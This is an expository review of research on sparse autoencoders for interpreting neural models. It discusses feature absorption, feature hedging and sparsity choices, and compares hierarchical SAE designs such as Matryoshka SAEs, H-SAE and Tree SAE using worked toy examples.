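A picture can also show several breeds of dog. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out the cheapest code for this case. Each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the parent they share and $r_i$ is what distinguishes child $i$. The penalty is $\lambda$ for each active feature, whatever its strength. With $k$ children present, the costs are:

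| Active features | Penalty | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| One per child | $\lambda k$ | 0 |
| Parent only | $\lambda$ | $\alpha^2 k$ |
| Parent and one per difference $r_i$ | $\lambda (k+1)$ | 0 |

The parent alone is cheaper than the children when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha = 1$, this threshold is 2 with two children and 1.33 with four. Chanin and colleagues describe the case of a single child, which has no threshold because using the child feature alone always gives a lower loss. With several children, the children disappear instead above the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although it is the reverse of the case where the dog feature is silent.

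The last row of the table shows the faithful hierarchy, with both levels active. Its loss is always $\lambda$ higher than that of the children alone, so it is never the optimal code, however weak the penalty. In trained TopK SAEs, the switch from children to parent came within one active feature of the calculated prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionary kept a parent alongside features for the differences.

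### The first letters of words

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to look for absorption in real language models, because they needed concepts for which they knew the right answer. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so "starts with S" is a parent of "short", just as "dog" is a parent of "poodle". They gave the model examples such as "mirth has the first letter: M", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply, and recorded the activation at the new word.

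They mostly used Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs that have about 16,000 or 65,000 features. They also trained their own SAEs on two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In total they tested hundreds of SAEs, including some with an L1 penalty and some with TopK.

A word's spelling gives the right answer, but it doesn't show whether the model's activation contains that answer. To check this, they trained a linear probe for each letter on 80 per cent of the words and tested it on the rest. If the probe detects an S word and the SAE's S feature doesn't, the activation contained the information and the feature missed it.

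For each letter, they took the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. No SAE did as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active features, the letter features were usually right when active but missed many words. In SAEs with many active features, the letter features missed fewer words but also responded to words starting with other letters.

One of these, feature 6510 in an SAE at layer 3, seems to be a good detector of words that start with S, scoring 0.81 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But it does not activate on "short". Feature 1085 activates instead, and also does so on variants such as "SHORT".

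Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But on "short" it activates about five times as strongly as feature 6510 usually does, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as feature 6510 usually would.

The researchers then switched off features one at a time and measured how far the score of the correct letter fell relative to the average of the other letters. Feature 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while no other feature came close to 0.5. When they removed the S direction from feature 1085 before switching it off, the effect vanished. This rules out the possibility that the S feature was merely too weak on this word to count as active, because the SAE had put information about the first letter into the feature for the word.

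The direction $q$ in the poodle example has a similarity of 0.71 to its parent, which would be easy to notice. Feature 1085 has a similarity of only 0.12, probably because most of its direction encodes other things about the word, so it doesn't look like an S feature.

### How often it happens

A letter feature can also miss words because of ordinary splitting. In one SAE, words starting with a lowercase "l" and those starting with a capital "L" have separate features. Both are easy to find and name, so Chanin and colleagues didn't want to count this as absorption. They gave a classifier one more feature at a time, and treated an added feature as part of a split if it raised the score by more than 0.03.

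A word counted as absorbed if all of these letter features were silent on it, the probe still got it right, and one other feature clearly supplied the letter. That feature needed a similarity to the probe above 0.025 and an effect on the model's answer at least 1.0 larger than the next feature's. The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classified correctly}}.$$

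Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. It varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers.

The true rate is probably higher, because this definition excludes words where several features share the absorbed letter or where the letter feature is only weakened. It also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the activation at the word has little effect on the answer.

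*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, has a less strict score. It is the share of the reconstruction along the probe's direction that comes from absorbing features instead of the letter's own. If the letter features add 3 and the absorbing features add 1, the score for that word is 25 per cent. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports scores of 36.3 ± 20.2 at layer 10 and 33.1 ± 19.4 at layer 14, so roughly a third of the first-letter information came from absorbing features. Transcoders scored 28.6 and 25.0 at the same layers.

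Spelling may be an unusually bad case, because a language model rarely needs the first letter of a word and "starts with S" applies to thousands of unrelated words. There is less evidence that ordinary concepts are absorbed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives one example, where a general feature for ratings and rankings shows signs of being absorbed by a feature for university rankings. But the poodle arithmetic doesn't depend on what the concepts are. Peng and colleagues' explanation for the San Francisco features, that each place had to include part of the city's direction, also describes the same process.

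Absorption may also occur in images. It would explain the holes that Tinaz and colleagues found at the doors and windows of a church. A church door is nearly always part of a church, so a door feature could take over the church's direction there.

### Dictionaries that are too small

Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, but small ones have a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has no room to represent two related concepts separately, it learns a mixture of them rather than just one. They call this feature hedging.

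Take the dogs again, and suppose the SAE has a single feature. A fifth of the activations contain a dog that isn't a poodle, 5 per cent contain a poodle, and the rest are zero. Let the feature point along $\cos\theta\; p + \sin\theta\; c$, with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. The average reconstruction error is

$$E(\theta) = 0.3 - 0.2\cos^2\theta - 0.05\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2.$$

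A pure dog feature, with $\theta = 0$, has an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when $\theta$ is about 13 degrees and the direction contains roughly a quarter as much $c$ as $p$. The researchers trained a one-feature SAE with these probabilities and got the same mixture. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent this, because poodles already activate the dog feature, so adding some poodle to it doesn't make it active more often.

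Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy. If two concepts tend to appear together, the feature for one includes a positive component of the other. If they tend to exclude each other, that component is negative.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | preference for sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Features in the dictionary | one for each concept | one for two concepts |
| Concepts affected | parent and child | any correlated concepts |
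| Gets worse with | larger dictionaries | smaller dictionaries |

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it. If an old feature had contained part of a concept that a new feature now represented, the old feature's direction should move away from that concept. In a separate trial, they added only one feature, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

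On Gemma 2 2B, they tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features. Hedging was much more severe at 4,096 features and below, but no dictionary was free of it. Kong and colleagues' SAEs for Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 5,120 features, only slightly more than 4,096. The comparison is loose, since a location in an image may involve fewer concepts than a word in a text. Nobody has measured hedging in those SAEs.

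### The wrong number of active features

Most papers treat the sparsity level $K$ as a trade-off between a cleaner code (smaller $K$) and a better reconstruction (larger $K$). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that $K$ has a correct value, the average number of concepts actually present, and that an SAE with a different value learns wrong features.

They built activations from 50 perpendicular concepts, some of which tended to appear together or to exclude each other. On average, 11 were present at once. An SAE that also averaged 11 active features learned all 50 correctly. With 18 active features, it learned many correctly and mixed up others. With five, every feature was a mixture of concepts.

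This happens for much the same reason as hedging. An SAE that can use only five features for 11 concepts leaves most of them out. It can reduce the resulting error by adding to each concept's direction a little of the concepts that usually occur with it, and subtracting a little of those that usually don't. In the researchers' example, a feature for French poetry might include a negative component for Harry Potter.

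With five active features, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73. An SAE built with the 50 correct directions and also limited to five active features had an error of 4.88, so choosing between the two by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary. In a smaller test with two concepts present on average, training also moved an SAE with a limit of 1.8 away from the correct directions it started with.

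*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar mismatch on a larger artificial dataset, where the type of SAE with the best reconstruction had some of the worst features.

Nobody knows how many concepts are present in a real activation, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an indirect measure, the average similarity between feature directions. Features that mix concepts have some of them in common, which makes their directions more similar. In the artificial data, the average similarity was lowest with exactly 11 active features. In SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 were active. SAEs with about 200 active features were also the best at classifying texts using only a few features. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features.

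The figure of 200 is a rough guide, because in one layer of Gemma the similarity was almost flat over a wide range above it. There may be no single correct value, since at 750 active features some features seemed cleaner and others more mixed. In the first-letter experiment, the letter features worked best with 25 to 100 active features, depending on the layer, and those for rare letters such as Z worked best with the fewest.

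Still, making a code sparser can make it less faithful. Kong and colleagues compared $K = 4$, 10 and 100 for Stable Diffusion by how neatly the heatmaps divided a picture, but this measure doesn't show whether a feature's direction mixes several concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's check on the directions needs no labels and would be easy to run on the same SAEs.

### What a silent parent shows

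For "short", the dense activation revealed a concept that the sparse S feature missed, which is the opposite of what Kong and colleagues claim. So when an SAE has no feature for a general concept, or has one that fails to activate when it should, that is no evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Absorption also undermines the natural test for a hierarchy, which checks whether the parent feature is active whenever the child is. After full absorption, no input activates both the poodle feature and the dog feature, so the pair would score zero and look like mutually exclusive concepts, such as cats and dogs.

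Kong and colleagues' graphs partly avoid this problem because each timestep has its own SAE. An eye feature at timestep 100 can't replace a face feature at timestep 899, since the two never compete for the same ten places. Within one timestep, though, a feature for a particular kind of face could still switch off the general face feature, which would then be missing from the table for pictures of that kind of face.

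Absorption leaves a trace of the hierarchy, because the child's direction now contains the parent's. When Leask and colleagues broke down the Einstein feature, one of its parts was words that start with a capital E. Chanin and colleagues suggest searching for such traces. After absorption, the parent's encoder subtracts the child, while the parent's decoder direction stays the same. This mismatch could point to parent-child pairs, although it might have other causes.

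The simplest proposed remedy is to make the encoder and decoder use the same directions, which rules out that mismatch. This removed absorption completely in *toy models of feature absorption in saes*, but only in artificial data with at most ten concepts. Matryoshka SAEs instead require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they have much less absorption on Gemma 2 2B. But that first part is in effect a small dictionary, so hedging is worse there, and Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso got better results on several tests by giving it less weight. In *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, Li and Ren divide the features into five groups and halve the sparsity penalty from each group to the next. Peng and colleagues'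 results suggest that a larger dictionary with a larger $K$ could reduce absorption without a new design.

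## Autoencoders trained to form a hierarchy

Absorption happens because keeping a general feature active doesn't lower an ordinary SAE's training loss once a more specific feature includes the general one's direction. Several groups have changed the training so that general features have a separate role. Some designs only sort features into levels, while others also assign each feature a parent.

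### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Its dictionary contains several smaller ones, and each must reconstruct the activation without help from the features outside it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the errors of all these reconstructions:

$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert_2^2.$$

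Another small term revives features that have stopped responding. In the main experiment, the set $\mathcal{M}$ contains the sizes 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. A feature among the first 2,048 is used in all five reconstructions, while one among the last 34,816 is used only in the largest.

The poodle example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose both dictionaries contain the dog feature, but only the larger one contains the poodle feature. The activation for a poodle is again $p + c$.

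| | Faithful code | Code after absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the smaller dictionary | 1 | 2 |
| Error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of strengths in the full code | 2 | 1.41 |

After absorption, the smaller dictionary has no active feature for a poodle, so its error rises by 1. If the L1 penalty applies once, to the full code, absorption reduces the penalty by only $0.59\lambda$. Absorption therefore lowers the total loss only when $\lambda$ is above about 1.7, and a penalty that strong would shrink a feature's strength from 1 to about 0.15. With TopK, the outcome depends on how else the SAE could use the place that absorption frees.

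Bussmann and colleagues first checked this on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child could appear only with its parent. In a standard SAE, the parent features stopped activating when their children were active. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parents stayed active, and the learned directions matched the true ones with little overlap.

They saw the same difference in a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, its counterpart no longer responded to "Lily", which had a feature of its own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for Lily and Sue, and its feature for female names still responded to both.

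The largest test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared Matryoshka SAEs with six flat designs. All of them saw the same data in the same order. The closest comparison is BatchTopK, which selects active features by the same rule but has no nested dictionaries. With an average of 40 active features per token, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
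| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variation in activations explained, per cent | 70 | 72 |

Nesting nearly removes absorption on this test but makes reconstruction slightly worse, by two percentage points. That loss doesn't seem to affect Gemma's predictions much. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into the model, its predictions worsened about equally with both designs, at least when many features were active.

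The Matryoshka features were also better at separating concepts. On 35 yes-or-no classification tasks, on topics such as sentiment and profession, the single best Matryoshka feature consistently outperformed the best BatchTopK feature. In another test, Bussmann and colleagues trained a classifier on data where profession and gender went together, then switched off the gender features to see if the classifier got better at recognizing professions. The Matryoshka SAEs did better than all six alternatives. They also did best when the researchers switched off the features for one class and checked whether classifiers for other classes still worked.

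These results compare SAEs with one another, not with probes on dense activations. On language models trained only on chess or Othello, where the researchers knew which facts about the board to look for, the Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage. This may be because a list of which piece stands on which square has little hierarchy for the nesting to preserve.

### Who chose the five levels

Researchers choose the number of levels in a Matryoshka SAE, and Bussmann and colleagues tried several. With three nested dictionaries, the SAE behaved more like a flat one. With ten, it had slightly less absorption, but its features were harder to interpret and its reconstructions hurt Gemma's predictions more. They recommend five as a reasonable balance between these scores, so the number doesn't indicate how many levels of generality Gemma has.

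The weight given to each dictionary is a choice too. Weighting each dictionary by the number of features it adds improved Gemma's predictions but made absorption worse. Putting less weight on the smallest dictionary also limits hedging, so the right weight probably depends on whether absorption or hedging matters more for the task.

It's also not obvious that the early features are the general ones. In another Matryoshka SAE, with 36,864 features, about 32 were active at a time, and 22 of those came from the first 2,304, or 6 per cent of the dictionary. Features that are active frequently are often general, but not always. Training favors features that reduce the error on many tokens, and a feature for commas could do this as well as a feature for animals.

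A Matryoshka SAE doesn't link features to parents either. To draw trees, Bussmann and colleagues used a separate procedure on ordinary dictionaries of increasing size. They compared the activations of a broad and a narrow feature on the tokens where the narrow one was active, and linked the two if the similarity was above 0.6. When a narrow feature had several possible parents, they kept only the most similar one to make the drawing a tree. They warn against taking these trees as a full picture of the model.

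*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that autoencoders will learn the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. A general feature that keeps its full range in one run may therefore be missing from another.

### The difference between a child and its parent

Designs with explicit parents start from a finding about dense vectors. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model, where every token $y$ in the vocabulary has a fixed vector $g(y)$, called its unembedding. If $\ell$ is the model's final activation, the log-odds between two possible next tokens are

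$$\log \frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_0)} = \ell \cdot \big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big).$$

Suppose a vector $v_{\text{animal}}$ represents the concept "animal" and nothing else. Adding it to $\ell$ should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't make "dog" more likely relative to "eagle". By the formula, this requires $v_{\text{animal}} \cdot g(\text{dog}) = v_{\text{animal}} \cdot g(\text{eagle})$. Every animal word must contain the same amount of the animal direction, and whatever distinguishes one kind of animal from another must lie at right angles to it. With suitable lengths for the vectors, Park and colleagues prove that

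$$v_{\text{parent}} \cdot \big(v_{\text{child}} - v_{\text{parent}}\big) = 0.$$

The poodle example has this structure, called hierarchical orthogonality. The dog vector is $p$ and the poodle vector is $p + c$. The difference $c$ is at right angles to $p$, but the poodle vector is only 45 degrees from the dog vector. Park and colleagues therefore suggest that an SAE with separate features for animal, mammal and bird may not separate such similar directions well, and that features for the differences would be easier to separate.

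They tested the prediction on Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by generality. They used 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. Before estimating the concept vectors, they whitened the unembeddings, or rescaled them to vary equally in all directions.

Held-out words that belonged to a concept had projections close to 1 on the concept's vector, while random words had projections close to 0. Moving along the direction from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the log-odds between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. This separation holds much less well for single words than on average. The second figure has a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds changed by a factor of three or more for many individual pairs of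 words.

### Right angles that come for free

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the right angles Park and colleagues found are a by-product of this fact and of whitening, which pushes the word vectors further apart. They repeated the analysis with nonsense categories, each made of about 100 unrelated objects, and then with random unembeddings instead of a trained model's, and got the same result both times. Even words for joy were centered near zero on the axis for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative values.

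A small example shows how a meaningless hierarchy can pass. Take six words whose vectors $a, b, c, d, e, f$ have length 1 and are all perpendicular. Call the first three "bleggs", and call the first of those a "lant". If a concept's vector is the average of its words, then

$$\frac{a+b+c}{3} \cdot \Big(a - \frac{a+b+c}{3}\Big) = \frac13 - \frac13 = 0.$$

Golechha and colleagues write the blegg vector as a sum, but the result holds only for the average, which Park and colleagues' choice of length also gives. The right angle appears because the lant is one of the words in the blegg average, regardless of what the words mean.

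Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this and tested randomly chosen parents, which moved the cosine far from zero. Near-perpendicular vectors should behave this way. If a child and a false parent are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the false parent and the child minus the false parent is −0.71. High dimension alone therefore doesn't explain the near-zero cosine for true parents, although shared words could.

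In the more important control, Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from a separate random sample of 70 per cent of its words, so the parent's sample no longer included all the words in the child's. The cosine stayed near zero with the real unembeddings. It fell to around −0.2 when they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, which is about what meaningless categories should give. Averaging perpendicular word vectors under the same sampling gives −0.16 if the child has a quarter of its parent's words, and −0.24 if it has half.

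I think this is a good answer for parent and child concepts. In the real model, the animal words left out of the sample still resemble those that stayed in, but after shuffling they don't. The objection is stronger against Park and colleagues' other right angles, such as the one between "animal" and the difference between "bird" and "mammal", because random vectors would produce that one too.

The finding is also limited to unembeddings and to concepts that fit in one token, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out. This excludes a pair such as Babe Ruth and baseball player. SAEs, however, usually work on the activations of earlier layers.

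### Hierarchy from word counts

Hierarchical orthogonality is visible in dense vectors, without any sparse code. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) suggest that this is because words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In their data, each additional step in the WordNet tree reduces this tendency to about 29 per cent of its previous value.

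Older word vectors such as word2vec come almost directly from a table of these co-occurrences. Each dimension captures one pattern in the table, with the strongest patterns first. For example, a tree might have "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and then flower, tree, bird and fish. With Nava and Wyart's fitted curve, the pattern that separates plants from animals has a strength (an eigenvalue) of 2.71, and the one that separates birds from fish has a strength of 1.80, so the broader division comes first. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for regular trees whenever co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance.

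They found the predicted order in word2vec vectors and, to a striking degree, in Gemma 2B's unembeddings. So a language model may end up with this geometry just by learning which words occur together, without any special machinery for hierarchies. The hierarchy is real in the sense that it is in the model's weights, but it comes from the text. Dense vectors already show this coarse-to-fine order of concepts, so sparsity isn't needed to reveal it.

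### A small autoencoder under each feature

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, which shares two authors with Park and colleagues' paper, turns this geometry into a design called H-SAE. Each feature in the main dictionary has its own small SAE, which the researchers call an expert. For a "dog" feature, the expert should hold the breeds. The reconstruction is

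$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } K} \Big( z_j d_j + U_j\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j x) \Big).$$

The matrix $V_j$ projects the activation onto a space of only four or eight dimensions, where the expert activates one of its 16 or 64 features. $U_j$ then maps the result back. For a poodle, the main feature supplies $p$ and the expert supplies $c$. The expert runs only if its parent is among the $K$ most active features, so the poodle feature can't be active without the dog feature. The loss also includes a tenth of the error that the main dictionary makes by itself, so that its features represent something themselves instead of only switching experts on.

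The researchers trained H-SAEs with $K = 32$ on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected as the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. Reconstruction improved considerably. An H-SAE with 64 features per expert matched a flat SAE that needed four times as much computation.

That is a good improvement for the computation used, but it is not yet evidence that Gemma's concepts form a hierarchy. Each of the 32 active parents has one active child, so an H-SAE can describe a token with 64 features, while the flat SAE has 32. The H-SAE with about 16,000 parents and 16 children for each also has roughly 260,000 features below the top level. More features should improve the reconstruction even if the children are unrelated to their parents. A flat SAE with $K = 64$ would be a fairer comparison.

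The other measurements concern the top level. As the dictionary grew, absorption increased more slowly than in flat SAEs. The researchers also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest features at the end of each version. English and French shared an average of 3.8 of the eight with an H-SAE and 3.1 with a flat SAE. French and Spanish shared 5.1 and 4.4, respectively. Features that depend less on language are plausibly more general, though the gain is less than one feature out of the eight.

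The paper relies on examples to show the hierarchy itself. A marriage feature has children for divorce, engagement and marriage, and a feature for question words has children for "what", "where" and "who". A Bay Area feature has Stanford as a child, which is a part-whole relation, and one child of an airport feature simply responds to the token "airport". The experts seem to sort whatever varies when the parent is active, whether or not the children are kinds of the parent concept.

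On Gemma's unembeddings, many of the experts contributed almost nothing. For "Chicago", a feature for US states was active and its expert clearly selected Midwestern states, but for most words the child feature's strength was close to zero. Perhaps those parents have no natural subdivisions, in which case giving every parent the same number of children is too rigid.

### A forest that grows during training

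In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) use training to determine which features belong together. They train four SAEs at once on the same activations, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features, and about 50 active features in each. Every 5,000 training steps, they assign each feature a parent, which is the most similar feature in the next smaller SAE. The least similar 20 per cent get no parent, since some concepts may not belong under any other. This produces separate trees in which a parent has 1.6 children on average.

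Let $f(x) = z\,d$ be what a feature adds to the reconstruction. An extra term in the loss pushes each parent to agree with the sum of its children:

$$\Big\lVert f_{\text{parent}}(x) - \sum_{\text{children}} f_{\text{child}}(x) \Big\rVert_2^2.$$

During training, the program also replaces a random 5 per cent of the features with their children, so the reconstruction has to work with either.

A child feature in the forest differs from one in an H-SAE. An H-SAE represents a poodle as the dog feature plus a correction, with both active in the same code. In the forest, the poodle feature in a larger SAE replaces the dog feature, so it has to contain the dog direction itself. If the dog feature adds $p$ and the poodle feature adds $p + c$, the extra term equals $\lVert c \rVert^2 = 1$. The term would be zero only if the child added nothing new to its parent, so Luo and colleagues give it a weight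 of only 0.01.

Their forests contain sensible branches. A feature for science, technology and research has a child for scientific disciplines, which has one child for the words "science" and "scientists" and another for names such as biology and physics. A feature for time divides into daily and longer timescales.

Luo and colleagues treat feature splitting as evidence of a hierarchy in the model, whereas Bussmann and colleagues treat it as a defect. Leask and colleagues' example of colors and shapes is a problem for Luo and colleagues' view, because the forest would record the split of "blue" into "blue square" and "blue circle" as a branch. Since each child can have only one parent, the forest would also have to put "blue square" under either "blue" or "square", although "blue square" belongs equally to both.

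### False children

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that unrelated features can pass the usual test for a hierarchy, which requires the parent to be active whenever the child is. One feature in the paper responds to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It was active whenever any of three other features was. Two of these were specialized time features, but the third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was only very weakly active on those words, but a test that counts any activation above zero would still classify all three features as its children.

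Features that are active on many tokens cause a similar problem. One was active on 20 per cent of tokens and had no meaning the researchers could identify, yet by this test it was the parent of many interpretable features.

Cao and colleagues add a condition on directions. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child is active and take its direction, $d_c^*$, as the true direction of the child concept. The score of a pair is

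$$S = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big),$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the directions of the child and parent features. Both must point partly toward the child concept. If the probe finds $(p + c)/\sqrt2$ for poodles, a dog feature along $p$ and a poodle feature along $c$ each have a product of 0.71, so the pair scores 0.71. A parent at right angles to the concept would score 0, however often it was active. In the example with the time words, the political feature had a much lower score than the two genuine children.

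The two conditions detect different errors. After full absorption, the dog feature and the merged poodle feature would still score 0.71 because their directions remain related, but they would never be active together.

The Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. Every feature below the top level has an assigned parent, and the program sets the child's strength to zero unless the parent is active. The loss adds up the errors at each level, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the program reassigns children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens, favoring parents with a larger total error on the examples where they are active. If two parents have total errors of 90 and 30, and there are four children to assign, the first gets three and the second gets one, which gives an error of 30 per child.

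This keeps features from dying, but the program assigns children where the error is large rather than where the meaning fits, so later training has to supply the meaning. The gate guarantees that the parent is active whenever the child is, for any pair in the tree. Testing for this pattern therefore provides no evidence for the links of a Tree SAE, and only the score based on directions could count against them. Cao and colleagues report that their design learns many more pairs that satisfy both conditions than other SAEs do, with absorption and reconstruction about as good as those of the best alternatives.

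### Concepts of concepts

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a concept hierarchy from the bottom up in *Cascaded Sparse Autoencoders Learn Multi-Level Visual Concepts in Multimodal LLMs*. They study language models that also accept images, including Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA. An ordinary SAE learns features from the models' activations. A second SAE then takes each feature's direction as a data point and learns to reconstruct it from a smaller dictionary. If the directions for "barrel" and "drum" share a component, the second SAE can learn it as "cylinder".

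Zhao and colleagues use nearly the same method as Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE, but they use it to find parents, while Leask and colleagues used it to argue that narrow features are composites. Zhao and colleagues also train both SAEs at once instead of training the second on a finished dictionary. Because the second SAE's loss includes the first's directions, joint training can pull those directions into groups that are easy to summarize. Some of the grouping may therefore come from the method's design and not from the model.

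Zhao and colleagues prove that a more obvious design, feeding the sparse code of one SAE into a second, sparser one, fails in general. If two features are active with independent strengths and the next level may use only one feature, that feature's single value can't encode both strengths, so the first code can't be recovered. Training on directions avoids this because the upper level never has to reproduce the code for a particular picture.

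They also criticize the Matryoshka design, which researchers have applied to the image model CLIP as well as to Gemma. Every reconstruction uses the first features, so an early feature that helps the reconstruction but has no useful meaning affects every level. With five nested dictionaries, its error counts five times. This analysis assumes perpendicular features and a linear encoder, so it describes a risk but doesn't show how large that risk is in a trained SAE. Zhao and colleagues report more coherent groups of concepts than existing SAEs produce, and they can steer a model's output with a whole group at once.

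### One feature at a time

The designs so far change the dictionary or the loss. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder. Their SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. Starting with the activation as the residual $r$, it repeats three steps:

1. Find the feature whose direction has the largest product $d_j \cdot r$.
2. Give this feature the strength $z_j = d_j \cdot r$.
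3. Subtract its contribution, $r \leftarrow r - z_j d_j$.

After each round, the remainder is perpendicular to the feature just chosen. This fits the geometry Park and colleagues described, where a child concept differs from its parent in a perpendicular direction. Costa and colleagues call a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if features at different levels are perpendicular, while features at the same level may overlap.

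Suppose dog is $(1, 0, 0)$, cat is $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and the poodle feature, which represents only what sets poodles apart, is $(0, 0, 1)$. Dog and cat overlap because both are animals. Now take a faint poodle, with the activation $(1, 0, 0.3)$:

| Feature | Product with the activation | Product after removing dog |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 0.8 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An encoder that compares every direction with the activation once and keeps the two largest dot products would select dog and cat. Matching pursuit selects dog, subtracts it from the activation, and then selects poodle. An ordinary SAE could learn to avoid selecting cat in an example this small, because its encoder doesn't have to use the same directions as its decoder. Avoiding such mistakes gets harder when there are far more features than dimensions.

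Costa and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data generated from a known tree, varying how much the concepts within a level overlapped. They report that their SAE preserved both the overlaps within levels and the right angles between levels, while existing designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, did not. In models that process images, such as CLIP and DINOv2, matching pursuit also found features that ordinary encoders missed, including some shared between images and text.

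Each round can only reduce the error. The code after five rounds is also the beginning of the code after ten, so a user can choose the sparsity level after training. Changing $K$ in a trained TopK SAE often makes it worse.

But matching pursuit picks components in order of strength, not generality. If the poodle component in the example had a strength of 1.5, the algorithm would pick poodle before dog. Matching pursuit also doesn't rule out absorption. If the dictionary contains the merged direction $q = (p + c)/\sqrt2$, the algorithm picks it first for a poodle, and nothing remains for the dog feature to explain. The results on the artificial tree show that the method can recover a hierarchy when features at different levels are perpendicular. They don't show whether the activations of large models have this form throughout.

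### Testing an imposed tree

A design that requires levels will produce levels from any data. Its hierarchy is evidence about the model only if it fits better than something without that hierarchy, such as a flat dictionary or a tree with shuffled links. All six designs have been set against other SAEs, but the comparisons answer different questions:

| Design | What the researchers impose | Main comparison |
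|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Order of features, size of each level | Six flat designs on the same data |
| H-SAE | Two levels, equal number of children | Flat TopK SAE with the same $K$ |
| Feature forest | Four levels, at most one parent | Links drawn afterwards between separate SAEs |
| Tree SAE | Levels, children silent without parents | TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs |
| Cascaded SAE | Upper level built from feature directions | Other SAE designs |
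| Matching pursuit SAE | Features chosen one after another | Other SAEs on a known artificial tree |

Bussmann and colleagues' comparison is the best controlled of those on real activations, because the flat SAE differs from the Matryoshka SAE only in its loss. It shows that nesting protects general features but that the flat SAE reconstructs slightly better. A Matryoshka SAE has no parent-child links, so the comparison can't test such links.

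Luo and colleagues report that the links in their forest are stronger and make more sense than links drawn afterwards between separately trained SAEs. Their loss partly explains this, because it pushes parents and children to agree, while the separate SAEs are trained without that pressure. They also had a language model judge whether the linked features were related in meaning, and that result is harder to explain by the loss alone.

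The shuffled comparison is rarer. Park and colleagues ran one, but on dense vectors. The examples in the H-SAE paper would be more convincing if the paper compared them with a version that pairs each parent with another parent's expert.

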